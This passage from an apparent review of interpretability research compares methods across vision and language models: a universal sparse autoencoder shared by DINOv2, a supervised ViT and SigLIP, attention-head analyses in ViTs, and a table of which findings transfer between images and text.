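The comparisons between modalities all took place inside single models. To compare separate models, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 features. If the encoder for model $i$ produces the feature strengths $Z$ from the activations $A^{(i)}$, training minimises

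$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\|A^{(j)} - ZD^{(j)}\right\|_F$$

where $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary for model $j$ and $M$ is the number of models. At each step, one model's activations have to reconstruct those of all three. A feature for "dog face" is therefore useful if it helps to predict how every model represents that part of the image.

The reconstructions between models explained some of the variance in every pairing, so the models do represent some of the same information. To find out which features they share, the researchers counted how often each feature is active in each model and calculated

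$$\text{FE}_k = \frac{\sum_i s_{ik}\,\log(1/s_{ik})}{\log M}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is model $i$'s share of all the activations of feature $k$. A feature that is equally active in all three models scores 1, one that is equally active in two scores 0.63, and one that is active in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, while a second group clustered around 0.6.

A feature that is active on 100 patches in each model scores 1 even if only 30 of those patches are the same, so a high score doesn't mean that the models respond to the same things. The researchers therefore also measured how often a feature was active in all three models at once. For about 100 of the features that contributed most to the reconstruction, this happened at least half of the time. The proportion then declined gradually, and overall it was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the supervised ViT and 34% for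 SigLIP.

Some features were active almost only in DINOv2, including several for converging lines and tilted views. DINOv2 was trained on different views of the same image, which may explain both these features and its stronger object binding.

The shared training objective favours features that work for all the models, so it may exaggerate how much the models have in common. Thasarathan and colleagues checked this by comparing the shared dictionary with sparse autoencoders trained on each model separately. Only 38% of the features had a close match for the supervised ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The team suggests that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2 also differ considerably, so many of the missing matches may be due to unstable training.

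The study covers only the final layer and doesn't intervene on the models. It provides evidence that some features carry over between image models, but doesn't show that the models build or use those features in the same way. The method also requires activations from the same patch in each model, and a photograph and a news article have no patches in common. The method would be easier to adapt to a summariser and the language model it came from, because both can read the same tokens.

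### Do images and text need the same kinds of head?

Joseph describes heads in a ViT's first layer whose attention follows corners, edges or other regular patterns in the grid of patches. Like the summariser heads that attend to a neighbouring word, these heads depend on position. The summariser heads survived pruning, but the evidence for the ViT heads comes from attention maps, so it isn't clear that they matter as much.

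Joseph also found that patching a head in layer 11 at the class token could change a ViT's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This shows that patching, a method from language research, can locate an influential head in an image model. The result comes from one image containing both animals, and Joseph lists as an open problem whether the head has the same effect in other images.

Copying heads are harder to compare because their definition depends on language. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but image patches have no single order, so "earlier" has no direct equivalent. In 2024, Joseph listed whether vision models have induction heads as an open problem and suggested that the answer might depend on the training objective.

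Researchers could test for induction heads in images using a model trained to fill in hidden patches. They could show it a repeating pattern in which a blue tile always lies to the right of a red one, and hide one blue tile. An induction head would attend to another blue tile beside a red one and copy its content to the hidden position. Removing the head should make the model worse at completing repeated patterns but have less effect on other images. Without such a test, a head that only attends to similar patches could be mistaken for a copying head.

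In the table below, "shown" means controlled tests in both settings support the transfer. "Partial" means the evidence covers only some models or only part of the claim.

| Method or finding | Transfer | Settings compared | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream decomposition | Shown for images; partial for summaries | Language models to CLIP and other ViTs; language models to summary errors | Exact sums and replacement with averages for images; measured changes in next-word predictions for summaries |
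| Sparse autoencoders | Partial | Language models to ViTs; language models to summary errors | Blind ratings, circuit tests and steering for images; error detection and individual interventions for summaries |
| Gradient-based circuit search | Failed for plain EAP; partial for improved versions | Short text prompts to ViTs and vision-language models; no established version for whole summaries | Circuit faithfulness compared with random circuits |
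| Outlier tokens | Shown, with differences in position and layer | Language models and ViTs | Interventions on neurons and activations in both |
| Specialised heads | Partial | Several CLIP models; no matched role shown between images and text | Text descriptions and head removal for CLIP; attention patterns and pruning for summarisers |
| Curve detectors | Shown between image models; no clear equivalent in text | InceptionV1 and a supervised ViT | Responses to generated curves and similar circuits |
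| Copying heads | Partial within text; untested for images in the work discussed here | Retrieval from long documents to answers and summaries | Masking heads and adding noise to their attention |
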